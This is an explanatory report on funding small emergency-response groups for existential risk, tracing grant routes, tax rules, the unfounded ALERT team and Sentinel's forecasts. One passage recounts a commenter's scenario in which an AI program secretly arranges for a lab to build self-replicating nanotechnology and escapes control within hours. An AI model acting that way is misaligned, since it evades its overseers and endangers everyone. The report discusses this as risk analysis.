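# Small grants for emergency-response groups in existential-risk work: the case for and against

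## What small emergency-response grants are and who makes them

A rapid-response organisation is a group that aims to detect an emerging catastrophe, or to act on it, within hours to weeks. Such catastrophes include pandemics, wars between nuclear powers and accidents with advanced AI. These are all global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of very large harm worldwide, whether or not they threaten extinction. Existential risk is a narrower term for risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

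Few emergency-response groups for existential risk exist outside government, and some began on less than $50,000. Sempere and Sur (2024) make the case for one of them, Sentinel, in *Sentinel Funding Memo*. Sentinel started in 2023 on small donations. They argue that states and other large institutions often move slowly in a crisis, and that acting even a day sooner is worth a lot when the potential loss is extreme.

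Their plan splits the work between two teams. A foresight team monitors events, forecasts where they may lead and raises the alarm. An emergency response team might then warn people who can intervene, put up a website, gather data, or carry out a plan that another organisation wrote in advance. Most members of the response team are reservists, people with other jobs who have agreed to join at short notice.

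Detection has a modest, steady cost, which is mostly wages. Sentinel's founders put the cost of their five part-time forecasters at about $85,000 a year (rai and NunoSempere, 2025, *Sentinel*), so $50,000 pays for roughly seven months of their work. The forecasters accept below-market pay because they believe in the project, and a group without that goodwill would get fewer months for the same money. Response costs come in larger chunks. A paid leader for a year, an alert system, a cash reserve and three practice drills come to $425,000 at the founders' prices, and in late 2025 they had funded none of it. A donor with $50,000 could pay for the drills but would have nobody to run them.

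### Four routes to a grant

In this report, a small grant is one below $50,000. An institutional grant is one that the staff or a committee of a foundation or fund approves after formal review. Larger grants usually go through such a review, and small ones usually do not.

Crowdfunding is the loosest way to fund these groups. In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere posted a proposal on Manifund, a platform where applications, donations and comments are public, and asked a few people to put in $20,000 to $50,000 each to start an emergency team. Each donor decided alone and, judging by the comments on Manifund's *ALERT* page, did little checking. Joel Becker offered $5,000, disclosed that Sempere was a friend, and wrote that he had given almost no thought to who should lead such a project. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, approved it in a few lines. The reporting afterwards was better. Sempere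 answered questions about progress on the same page and conceded that detection was going better than response.

A fund with many small donors does not have to make small grants. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, also runs a public fund that raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025. Longview's grantmakers decide where the money goes, and that year they made six grants, which they described in an annual report.

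Regranting gives a chosen individual, the regrantor, a budget from which to recommend grants on their own judgement. Manifund's regrantors are experts who each have at least $100,000 and don't need to persuade a committee. They vet applicants mainly by what they already know about them, and their reasoning is then published. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants, averaging about $14,000 each, for the cycle that ended in mid-2026.

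The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, runs a version in which the person who picks the grant later gets a mark for it. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 "speculators" hold budgets averaging around $500,000, and each can approve an urgent grant alone. The fund's next full round then evaluates the grant, and the speculator's budget changes accordingly:

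new budget = old budget − grant + (assessed value × multiplier)

The assessed value is the evaluators' estimate of the grant's worth relative to the best dollar in the round, so it is lower than the grant itself. The multiplier is the same for every speculator and depends on how much Tallinn chooses to put back into the scheme. In the fund's example, a speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant, which the evaluators value at $33,000. The multiplier is 3, so she ends with $249,000. With a multiplier of 1, she would have ended with $183,000.

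This is a rare form of accountability, but it rewards a speculator for predicting what other grantmakers will think some months later, which is not quite the same as predicting what the project will achieve. Applicants who want money quickly must still complete the full application.

The third route, the small-grants fund, has changed a lot in 2026. For nine years the obvious place to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund, where a panel of managers read open applications. Most of the managers worked mainly on research or on running organisations, and made grants part-time. EA Funds, which housed the fund, reports more than 820 grants since 2017 for just under $35 million, an average of around $42,000.

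The LTFF's managers are now closing the fund, mainly because they have more valuable things to do with their time, according to one of them in *Closing the LTFF* (2026). Another reason directly concerns small and unusual grants. Payments to individuals, for-profit companies and projects near policy work took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the charity behind the fund, and the writer had begun to consider only grants that the charity could comfortably handle.

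EA Funds has opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time team, open applications and a commitment to quarterly public reports. It will support forecasting, but it funds work on biosecurity and nuclear risk only where it overlaps with AI, so a group that watches for every kind of catastrophe fits its scope only partly.

The old fund's managers will oversee the distribution of up to three quarters of its remaining money, mostly through a new platform. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes the platform, on which evaluators rank projects and funders choose which evaluators to follow. It accepts individuals and groups without charitable status, and charges 5% in fees. Funders can also appoint "direct grantors", who pay immediately when a project cannot wait for the next round.

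Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest funder of AI safety work. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes a typical grant. An investigator usually finds the grantee rather than waiting for an application. The investigator spends one to three months on the case, and the grantee spends about 20 hours answering questions about plans, obstacles, budget and likely impact. Senior staff then decide, often within a week or two. Finally, an outside partner does the legal checks and pays the grant. In 2024 the median wait at this last stage was 22 days for a US nonprofit or an individual, and 40 days for a nonprofit abroad.

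After paying a grant, the foundation requires no formal written report by default, unless the law or a funding partner requires one, as with many grants to individuals. Investigators commonly check in every six months, but may not check in at all on smaller grants. Most of the review therefore happens before payment, which is roughly the reverse of Manifund's approach.

Coefficient Giving has ways to move faster. Some senior staff have small pools for "discretionary" grants that skip the standard approval. Applicants can also flag a deadline, but in one programme area Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, usually aimed to decide within eight weeks and would not guarantee a much faster decision. Scope is another obstacle. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund covers work that falls outside its AI and biosecurity funds, and has given over $400 million in more than 250 grants.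 The fund's stated focus is on research, community-building and careers, with no mention of emergency teams.

Grant sizes vary as much as procedures do. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited applications for far larger sums than any regrantor handles. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest whose figures are partly best guesses, reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 grants from about $35 million in 2025. A panel of recommenders advises Tallinn in the fund's main round. The fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds.

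| Funder | Size of grant | Stated time |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund, regrantors | $5,000–$50,000 | Under a week from recommendation to payment, when needed |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, speculation grants | No stated range | A week at the earliest; no fixed limit |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Typically under $150,000 | No figure published yet |
| *Lightcone Commons* | $15–25 million expected in the first round, all grants together | Two months from deadline to recommendation, then up to two more for payment |
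| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | About $390,000 on average in 2025 | Six to eight months |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance call | $200,000–$2 million a year | Two to four months for a typical Coefficient grant to a US nonprofit |

EA Funds thinks a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs at all, but acknowledges that large funders have good reasons for not making grants that small. The main reason is that a small grant can take as much time as a large one. If a grant takes twenty hours of the grantee's time, that is an hour for every $2,500 on a $50,000 grant, and an hour for every $50,000 on a $1 million grant. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 70 full-time staff at Coefficient for 226 listed grants in 2025, and one at Manifund for 234. This comparison makes Manifund look more efficient than it is, because the regrantors who choose its grants are not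 on its payroll, but the difference is still very large.

### Fiscal sponsors and the duties of foundations

A team that formed last month usually has no legal entity that can open a bank account, sign a grant agreement or answer for the money. It can use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status. Sempere wrote in his first proposal that he would rather not set up an institution. His later update lists a fiscal sponsor among the project's gains, and Sentinel has since registered as a charity itself. Some funders require one or the other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts non-profit applicants only if they have charitable status or a sponsor, and an individual needs the sponsor's agreement before applying.

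US tax law accounts for much of this caution. A private foundation owes an excise tax on any "taxable expenditure". Under the rules in *IRC Section 4945(h)*, from the IRS (the federal tax authority), this includes grants to organisations other than public charities, with a few exceptions. The foundation can avoid the tax on such grants by exercising "expenditure responsibility", which means making all reasonable efforts to see that the grantee spends the money solely for the stated purpose, obtaining full reports from the grantee, and reporting on the grant in detail to the IRS. In practice, this includes an inquiry before the grant and a written agreement with prescribed terms, according to *Expenditure Responsibility* by the law firm Adler & Colvin.

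A foundation that skips these steps faces a 20% tax ($10,000 on a $50,000 grant) and must correct the mistake, according to the law firm Quarles' *Risks in Making Foundation Grants to Organizations Awaiting Their Tax Exemption*. Paying a team member personally doesn't always avoid the problem. Adler & Colvin's *Expenditure Responsibility Primer* (2010) says a foundation needs the IRS to approve its procedures before it funds an individual for travel, study or similar purposes. For a group abroad, the IRS expects the foundation either to determine that the group is equivalent to a US public charity or to exercise expenditure responsibility.

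A foundation can still fund an unregistered team, but these rules add work, probably almost as much for a $30,000 grant as for a $3 million one. Using a sponsor removes most of that work, because the foundation is then paying a public charity. The tax applies to private foundations, not to people who give their own money to a new team, which may be part of why the first few thousand dollars tend to come from individuals.

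### The question

Is it better to give the next $50,000 to a small new group or add it to a large grant, after accounting for review costs, delay and possible harm?

Coefficient's hundreds of millions surely do more in total than any regrantor's budget, but where the next sum should go depends on counterfactual value, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. An organisation with $1 million may do nearly the same work with $1.05 million, while a new group may never start without its first $50,000. The group may also start anyway, since founders sometimes use their own money, as Sempere offered to do in part. People who try to quantify the benefit often use the basis point, which is one hundredth of a percentage point. A fall in existential risk from 10% to 9.99% is one basis point.

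Small grants have several advantages. They can arrive within a week, whereas a grant that takes four months is of no use to a team facing an emergency now. They can also be the first step in staged funding, in which a funder learns from a small trial at low cost and uses the results to decide whether to give more. A group with many small backers does not depend on one funder's decision for its survival. And regrantors hear about people and projects in their own circles that large funders miss or that are too small for them to consider.

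There are four objections to a $50,000 grant. First, it is too little to build a response, so it may fund warnings that nobody is ready to act on. Second, light checks invite adverse selection, in which projects that better-informed funders rejected tend to pile up with the funders who remain. Third, the evidence is thin. Some defenders appeal to hits-based giving, which accepts many failed grants in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for them, but they have to explain how anyone could tell a portfolio that hasn't had a large success yet from one that never will. Fourth, an emergency team can do harm, for instance by raising a false alarm. Having many independent funders makes this more likely through the unilateralist's curse: when any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic decides, so harmful projects go ahead too often.

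## ALERT, an emergency team planned in 2022 and never founded

ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team, was a plan for a reserve of researchers and managers who would leave their jobs at two days' notice when a global catastrophe threatened. (Longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority.) Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech published the plan in April 2022, after improvising a team during the COVID-19 pandemic. Within six months they had a board, seed funding and a list of volunteers, but they never had a director. The project faded out after the fund behind its one recorded grant collapsed in November 2022.

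### Epidemic Forecasting, the effort behind the plan

In early 2020 Kulveit was a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected epidemic modellers to serve prestigious customers such as the US and British governments, and to give most other countries little they could use. He spent about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to fill the gap. Then he started Epidemic Forecasting himself, with colleagues and with friends from the Czech branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

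The team's first product was a public dashboard, according to Jan Kulveit's *What we tried*. Skilled forecasters estimated unknown quantities, such as the true number of infections, for a few countries. Simple models extended those estimates to the rest of the world, and a large epidemic model then projected what would happen in each country with no restrictions, a mild response or a strong one. The team soon received more requests for tailored help than it could handle. It advised several regional governments in Pakistan and joined a modelling group under the Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, but turned away the health ministry of a country with more than 100 million people.

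The best-documented result is a 2020 paper in *Science* by Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* estimated how much seven measures had reduced transmission in 41 countries by the end of May 2020. Its model assumes that each measure multiplies the reproduction number (how many people one infected person infects on average) by its own factor, and estimates those factors from the dates of the measures and the later counts of cases and deaths. Closing schools and universities together had a large effect. A stay-at-home order added little once a country had closed schools and non-essential businesses and banned gatherings. The model could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, because most countries closed both at about the same time, and it could not fully rule out effects of voluntary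 caution. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) later studied Europe's second wave.

Other work mattered less than the team had hoped. The team helped one vaccine manufacturer forecast where infections would be high some months ahead, because a trial finishes sooner where many people are catching the disease. The virus then spread almost everywhere, so Kulveit judged that the advice made little difference. The team also dropped its database of government measures when another Oxford group released a similar one at the same time.

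Tim Telleen-Lawton, an individual donor, paid for the team's start. According to *How we failed* (Kulveit and Leech, 2022), another $100,000 to $500,000 in June 2020 would have paid for a dashboard that warned Western countries of new waves about three months ahead. A large funder outside effective altruism agreed to give $100,000, but Oxford could not accept the money on terms that let the team hire forecasters in time. The team then tried to receive it through a charity, but the funder could pay only charities it had vetted, and vetting would have taken too long and cost too much for such a "small" donation. No effective altruist funder provided the money instead.

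Kulveit declares his conflict of interest here, and nobody can know whether governments would have acted on the warnings. But whether or not the dashboard was any good, the team had a willing donor and no way to take the money. A charity that funders had vetted beforehand would have solved that problem.

The second lesson was about people. *Case for emergency response teams*, the ALERT proposal by technicalities (Leech's username) and Kulveit (2022), says the main bottleneck is often a shortage of project managers, especially those who can also do research. Epidemic Forecasting worked only because its core members already knew each other, and they think it would have done much better if they had trained together first.

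### Why a crisis might offer more influence

The motive for ALERT is an argument about timing, set out in *Hinges and crises* (Kulveit and technicalities, 2022). If this century has unusual influence over the long-run future, some years or months will probably matter far more than others, and some of those periods will look like crises at the time. In a crisis, governments adopt policies that were unthinkable a month earlier, as with border closures and stay-at-home orders in 2020. Powerful people are making actual decisions, so it is easier to see what advice might change than with work meant to help decades later. Sempere and Sur later made a similar argument for Sentinel, that long-range plans can rest on a mistaken model for years before anyone finds out. But only people who already have a policy proposal, a team of experts or the right contacts can make much use of a crisis.

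Most of this is plausible. The weak step is from "crises matter more" to "a small outside team matters more in a crisis", because a crisis also draws in everybody else. The proposal counts the extra resources as an advantage, but they also make each newcomer less necessary, as the two Oxford databases illustrate. Peter Wildeford of the research organisation Rethink Priorities commented under the proposal that his group had moved five researchers to COVID full-time in March 2020. It then kept only one on the subject, because it had found no tractable opportunities better than its normal work. He offered this as evidence that existing organisations can respond quickly. It does support that, but it also counts against the idea that a crisis is full of unusually good openings. Epidemic Forecasting, however, had more requests than it could handle, many from places that the leading modellers were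 not serving. Good openings therefore probably exist, but a team has to know where to find them.

Kulveit and Leech expect the lessons of COVID to apply to crises that last weeks or years, are at least partly visible, and give governments and the public some role. They expect those lessons to apply much less to an AI that escapes human control within hours.

Donald Hobson, a commenter, thought the fast case was the likely one for AI. In his scenario, a researcher runs a new program on a computer cluster, the program secretly arranges for a laboratory to make self-replicating nanotechnology, and outsiders notice nothing until the outcome is settled. Reservists with two days' notice would be useless. Kulveit replied that he gave this scenario less weight than some people do, and he described slower ones. Companies might hand more and more decisions to AI, persuasive systems might destabilise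 politics, or an AI built for hacking might cause a major disaster to which the world then reacts.

Even when a crisis is slow enough for a team to respond, the team needs something to do. In October 2022, Charles He argued that nobody had a good idea of what an emergency organisation for AI would do, and that its work would look much like that of existing AI policy groups. Haydn Belfield had already pointed to some examples, such as the ad hoc groups that formed when the European Union and the US standards agency NIST began work on rules for AI. These groups did respond quickly, but informal networks had managed this without reservists or a special legal entity.

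Leech largely conceded the point about war between great powers. He thought it unusually hard to influence from outside "with mere research and data", and suggested that ALERT could perhaps turn other groups' forecasts into advice for individuals on when to leave a city, or something similar. Of the catastrophes that most worry people in this field, the plan had a worked-out role for ALERT only in pandemics, and its founders had already lived through one.

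### The design

Technicalities and Kulveit rejected a full-time team because the people they most wanted would give up too much valuable work while waiting for an emergency. They proposed 30 to 50 reservists instead, perhaps in teams of five to ten, each more than 90% likely to switch to emergency work within two days. Even this demanding standard is not quite enough, because if each person independently has a 90% chance of turning up, a team of five will be complete 59% of the time and a team of ten only 35%. A real emergency would also affect many reservists at once, through illness, family duties or employers who suddenly need them. Technicalities and Kulveit allowed for some of this by planning to have more managers than the team needs.

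A dormant institution would support the reservists, already incorporated in several jurisdictions, with cash in its account and managers on call. This is the best-supported part of the design because it directly addresses the failure of June 2020. Its weakness is the dormancy, since an inactive organisation can hold money and contracts, but it is hard to see how it would earn a health minister's confidence. The proposal lists credibility among the four or five things the team needs, and Peter Slattery suggested in the comments that an institution should spend the quiet years building trust with the bodies it hopes to advise.

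One member of staff, originally called the secretary, would monitor world events and activate the right team when a risk crossed a clear threshold. The proposal says this threshold should be "relatively low", but a page later it says the bar for activating ALERT should be high. Perhaps these are consistent, if the team should act on a small probability of something enormous and ignore more likely events of ordinary size. But the proposal also predicts that most of the value will come from events nobody has foreseen, and nobody can write a threshold for those in advance. When Leech advertised the job, he gave some examples he called unvetted: COVID in late December 2019, a minor investigation of Russia and Ukraine from December 2021, any nuclear explosion, and a volcano behaving strangely.

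A threshold that is too low or too high causes problems. Julia Wise, who had recently tried to organise a similar effort on the risk of nuclear war, wrote that she had worried about wasting people's time if the work proved unimportant, and about asking for too little of their time if it proved vital.

Finally, everyone would meet once a year for an exercise of 7 to 14 days, on an invented problem or a minor real one. Epidemic Forecasting's experience strongly supports this. A ten-day exercise for forty people would take 400 working days, or almost two years of one person's labour, every year. This is easy to overlook because the reserve seems to need almost no resources.

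Connor Flexman, who had worked on Epidemic Forecasting, advised starting much smaller, so that early mistakes would not become part of a big organisation's culture. Leech agreed and left the matter to the future director. Two years later another commenter guessed that ALERT had failed by ignoring this advice. Leech disagreed, saying that ALERT had consisted of five people and a list of contacts to the end.

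He raised a different objection, that ALERT was taking up space that a better project could fill. He wanted a group to coordinate volunteers and aid in crises such as those in Afghanistan and Ukraine, and said he had not written up the idea partly because the ALERT proposal existed. Leech answered that ALERT had no plans for humanitarian work and named organisations that did it. He's own account weakens his complaint, since he also attributed the delay to the effort of writing and the attention his project would need from senior people. Still, an announced project can discourage rivals long before it does anything, and this does more harm if the project then stalls. The space ALERT had taken up was open again within about a year and a half, when Nuño Sempere took up the idea that became Sentinel.

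### What happened to the money

ALERT's only publicly recorded grant came through regranting by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. In its first public update, in June 2022, the fund said its main objective for the year was to test new funding models boldly, including regranting. Its list of regrants includes $150,000 towards creating ALERT, dated 27 July 2022. That was less than four months after the proposal, which is fast for a grant of this size.

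On 11 October Leech reported that ALERT had seed funding, a board with members from biosecurity and AI, and 50 candidate reservists. After 30 interviews and trials, it was also well advanced in hiring a director and other key staff. The reservists had not yet been confirmed. One volunteer wrote the next day that he wasn't sure whether he had signed up, and Leech explained that he was leaving confirmations to the director. Nobody had yet tested whether any of the fifty would come within two days.

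A month later FTX was failing. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November over possible "deception or dishonesty" in the business, as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. In an open letter, they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed (*FTX's 'Effective Altruism' Future Fund Team Resigns*, 2022).

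ALERT's grant was apparently one of them. Kulveit wrote about three years later that the team had almost been founded with a grant that FTX never paid, and that other funders had then declined to provide roughly $200,000 to $500,000. This seems to contradict Leech's report of seed funding. The most likely explanation is that Leech meant money awarded and Kulveit meant money received. Alternatively, a smaller sum may have come from somewhere else, or Kulveit may have meant a second, larger FTX grant that never appeared on the public list.

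The founders also explain the failure differently. In June 2024 Leech said the main obstacle had been looking for a director and funding at the same time, when each depended on the other, and he partly blamed his own lack of "pull". A good candidate is unlikely to leave a job for an organisation without money, and a funder won't commit to an organisation without a leader. Kulveit puts more weight on the lost grant and the other funders' lack of foresight. These explanations fit together, because the FTX money would have let the board offer someone a salary, and without it they again faced the problem Leech describes.

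ALERT seems never to have announced its end. It was still hiring in October 2022, but in late 2023, when Sempere sought money for his version, supporters spoke of it in the past tense. Leech then called ALERT his most important project of the previous year, which suggests it stopped in the months after FTX collapsed.

### Why other funders declined

No large funder appears to have published its reasons for turning ALERT down, so what is known is second-hand. Joel Becker, when he backed Sempere's revival in 2023, wrote that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had hesitated over projects like ALERT because it wanted the person in charge to meet a very high standard. He called his understanding rough and probably somewhat misremembered. He took the hesitation as a sign that the foundation was too distrustful of people outside its circle.

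If that was the reason, it was a fairly good one. The ALERT proposal says that strong leadership matters as much as expertise, and that its writers most lacked managers in 2020. Leech told applicants for the director's job that he had never set up a proper organisation or managed more than four people. A funder who read this could reasonably have decided to wait for a director. But the director was waiting for the funder, so the delay could itself keep the team from being founded.

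Another reason, in Kulveit's account, is that funders did not see the use of preparing for volatile periods in general, while they spent tens of millions on evaluations of AI models. He thinks this was a serious mistake. But a foundation that compares grants needs some estimate of what each will achieve, and a promise to be useful in a crisis no one can yet describe is very hard to score against a research project with a defined output. Kulveit and Leech had met the same difficulty in 2020, when by their own account they could not easily justify their work in advance by the usual tests of importance, tractability and neglectedness. It counts against ALERT that its backers had such trouble saying what it would do about AI or war, but the pandemic had recently caught almost everyone unprepared, which supports their case.

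Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for emergency forecasting early in the COVID pandemic if an established company could supply it, so it is hard to accuse the foundation of simply being slow. By 17 March 2020 it had hired the forecasting company Good Judgment to publish daily COVID forecasts, as Muehlhauser (2020) announced in *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*. According to Open Philanthropy, the contract was worth $75,500, not much more than a small grant. A second contract, with the company Hypermind, followed in February 2021 for $311,333, according to *Hypermind — COVID-19 Forecasting* by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of what Open Philanthropy recommends.

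Luke Muehlhauser, who handled the Good Judgment contract, also commented under technicalities and Kulveit's proposal in April 2022. He suggested that ALERT practise commissioning forecasts at short notice from companies like these. He meant this as friendly advice rather than a verdict on the project, but it hints at a cheaper alternative, in which a funder keeps a few suppliers on call instead of a reserve team.

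Forecasting would be only part of the job, though, and nobody offers a ready-made team that could advise a health ministry within a week. *Early-warning Forecasting Center*, a related proposal, described a body that would work rather like a hedge fund, turning many kinds of data into short-range predictions. Kulveit answered such comparisons by saying that ALERT was mainly about doing things, and that good forecasters may even tend to be worse at that.

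Kulveit and Leech also question whether the cautious approach is as safe as it looks. The Gates Foundation, a donor with strong vetting, had committed at least $400 million to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. They think the institute's COVID forecasts were bad and probably seriously misled governments in the first wave. They suggest a systematic review of such failures, which would be useful. This one example shows that vetting can miss large mistakes, but not that a lightly vetted team would have made fewer.

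### Relying on one funder, and the smallest workable team

Several other funders considered ALERT and declined, so the obvious lesson of the FTX episode, that a new group should not depend on one donor, would have been of little help to it. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, which is a weak source, Open Philanthropy opened an emergency application process for groups left without funding by the collapse. Whether ALERT applied is not public. Thirty people giving $5,000 each would have replaced the $150,000, but they would have had to commit before there was a director, with much less time to examine the plan than a foundation has.

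The sums involved suggest a minimum size for such grants. The regrant was $150,000, and the later requests were for $200,000 to $500,000. Kulveit, who would rather see a new ALERT than more money for Sentinel's response team, has since estimated that it would need about $1 million in unrestricted funding. Sentinel's $425,000 response budget is in the same range. These estimates may be high, since they come from people who wanted the money. Even so, a standing team must pay at least one capable person for long enough to recruit and train the others, and $50,000 will rarely cover that.

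The minimum seems to apply to staying ready between crises, when nobody feels any urgency and preparation competes with paid work. Epidemic Forecasting started with one private donor and a group of friends, but that was in the middle of a pandemic, when talented people were willing to drop other work and the Future of Humanity Institute already employed some of them.

A small grant might still have helped ALERT with one problem, which was that it needed a director to attract funders and funding to hire a director. With $50,000, the board could have hired its best candidate for a few months, run one exercise with ten reservists, and then approached larger funders with a named leader and a record of who turned up. This is close to what Flexman had recommended, and it would have addressed the doubt about leadership that Becker reported. It would not have addressed the other doubt, whether anyone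 should pay for a team to wait for a crisis that nobody can specify. A funder with that doubt would probably have refused the second grant as well.

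## Sentinel, started on small donations in 2023

When Nuño Sempere revived ALERT's idea in December 2023, he blamed the earlier failures on execution. In his proposal on Manifund, he wrote that the theory already existed and that reservists and forecasters were easy to gather, but each person who took up the project had given up when life got in the way. He also thought it was a mistake to seek a large budget first, because large funders are slow to act and slow to trust. So he asked a few individuals for $20,000 to $50,000 each.

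The first steps were cheap. Sempere wanted to find out which reservists could drop everything, and to have the most committed ask their employers in advance. He would then set up a crude way of calling the team together and run an exercise on an event its members had not foreseen. Connor Flexman had recommended a similarly small start to ALERT. Sempere called the project a bet on variance. He distrusted detailed predictions about AI, and the less predictable the future is, the better a general reserve looks compared with more specialised projects.

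### The first donors

Joel Becker explained his reasons at more length than the other early donors. He thought emergency teams were promising in principle and Sempere's plan was reasonable, and he believed that Gavin Leech supported it. The project also needed somebody to take responsibility, and Sempere was volunteering. Becker would have liked to offer more than $5,000, but he was dividing the rest of his Manifund budget among several projects before 31 December, so the amount had little to do with what the work would cost.

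He admitted that if he had thought more about who should lead the team, he might have decided that Sempere was the wrong person. He also doubted that the team could catch more emergencies in time while raising fewer false alarms, as the plan required, because improving one usually makes the other worse. And he was seriously concerned that the team might raise an alarm and nobody would respond.

For that reason he admired the design of his own project, Dendritic, which planned to combine monitoring, alarms and response, for biological threats only. He disclosed his role in it and his friendship with Sempere, and said he saw no immediate conflict but could imagine the two groups working together later. A foundation's conflict-of-interest policy might well have kept him out of the decision. But he published his interests and doubts alongside his offer, and no large funder published as much about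 its decision on ALERT.

Isaak Freeman then matched Becker "in reasoning and donation", so his gift rested on the same brief consideration and did not provide a second check. Leech knew more about the subject. He had personally verified that organisations wanted such a team's help and that volunteers wanted to provide it, and he thought Sempere had some rare and essential qualities but lacked others. He later joined the response team.

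According to the founders' later memo to funders, this first stage raised $10,000. Becker's and Freeman's gifts alone would account for that amount. The money covered a proof of concept with about five reservists and a first group of forecasters, partly because Sempere was hardly paying himself. In the founders' 2024 budget, their salaries came to $130,000 a year, so his unpaid work was probably worth more than anything the pilot paid for.

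Sempere would probably have started without the $10,000 in gifts, since he had planned to use his own money anyway. In a 2024 update, he wrote that another $5,000 to $10,000 would not remove any bottleneck. But he also wrote that early money from people he respected had made him more excited about the project, and that the public proposal had helped its supporters coordinate. The gifts may have helped him keep going, which matters if he was right about why his predecessors stopped.

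### Where the later money came from

By July 2024, a private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given Sentinel another $85,000 between them. Sempere had been putting off the fund's main application, which he found "baroque", but it led to Sentinel's largest publicly recorded grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $131,000 for Sentinel, payable through Epistea, a Czech non-profit. This includes a $10,000 speculation grant the fund had already awarded. If that was the fund's whole share of the July money, the private donor gave about $75,000.

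| When | Amount | From |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $10,000 | First donors on Manifund |
| July 2024 | $85,000 | A private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Autumn 2024 | About $42,000 | Crowdfunding on Manifund |
| Late 2024 | $131,000, perhaps overlapping with July by $10,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round |
| 2025 | $50,705 | ACX Grants ($50,000) and one other donor |

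The crowdfunding figure of $42,384 comes from Longterm Wiki and is less certain than the others. The $50,000 came from ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, and met about 3% of the $1.5 million goal Sempere had set.

By November 2025 Sentinel had about $700,000 in hand towards a budget of about $1.6 million, according to its founders, Rai Sur and Sempere (who post as rai and NunoSempere). That would last more than two years at its spending of $300,000 a year. The gifts in the table total about $320,000, so at least half the money in hand must have come from donors not listed there, even if Sentinel had spent nothing since it began. The public comments and declared conflicts in its early history make Sentinel's funding look open, but that openness does not extend to most of the money.

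Sentinel is also less independent of particular people than its five sources of money suggest. Alexander was one of six recommenders in the part of the 2024 round that produced almost all of the $131,000, and Sentinel had contributed to a bird flu analysis he published. Individual recommenders' choices are not public, so he may have had no part in that grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) does not list Sentinel, which may not have applied. The fund did recommend $750,000 for the forecasting platform Metaculus. In July 2026 Sentinel still named funding as a bottleneck, along with staff and distribution, but did not say how much money it had left.

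### The weekly brief and its forecasts

Most of this money has gone into detection. Software sorts through news (about two million items a week by late 2024), and the forecasters discuss what it finds and publish a weekly brief. The brief of 20 April 2026, in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* (Sempere, 2026), came out during the war between the United States and Iran. In it, the forecasters gave a 20% chance that hostilities would still be going on at the US midterm elections in November, and a 14% chance that a cyberattack or series of attacks would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year.

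Each forecast comes with a range, apparently from the lowest individual estimate to the highest. The range for the Iran question was 5% to 40%, so the forecasters disagreed widely. The same brief connected an obscure piece of news to the risk of a US civil war. Virginia had joined an agreement among US states to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. The forecasters' combined estimate of a civil war by 2030 was 2% if the agreement takes effect and 1.6% if it doesn't, though one forecaster's estimates were 7% and 2.5%. Few newspapers would offer numbers like these, and readers can check many of them later. But the brief also covers which party will win the Senate, and some of it is closer to a good general news digest than to a watch for global catastrophes.

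Sentinel's best-known success is its mpox forecast. In its late 2024 fundraiser on Manifund, it reported that it had correctly anticipated the World Health Organization's decision to declare an international emergency. It did not give the probability or say how far ahead it made the forecast. A 90% forecast the day before an expected announcement is worth much less than a 60% forecast a month earlier. Because the declaration is itself an official alarm, Sentinel at most warned its readers somewhat sooner.

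A broader measure is the Brier score, which rai and NunoSempere give as 0.1777. For questions with a yes-or-no answer, the usual version is:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

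Whether 0.1777 is good depends on the questions. If events happen 5% of the time, a person who always answers 5% will score about 0.048 without any special insight. If they happen 23% of the time, always answering 23% scores almost exactly 0.1777. On questions where yes and no are about equally likely, 0.1777 would show skill. The founders, who do not choose questions by difficulty, acknowledge this problem. They suggest comparing the score with Metaculus's score on AI questions or with the scores of individual members of Samotsvety, the forecasting group Sempere co-founded, but those forecasters answered different questions.

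A fair comparison needs other people to forecast the same questions at the same time. Samotsvety was tested this way in the CSET-Foretell forecasting tournament, which it won with a relative score about twice as good as the next team's, according to Alexander. Several of Sentinel's forecasters belong to Samotsvety, so this result is better evidence of their ability than the 0.1777.

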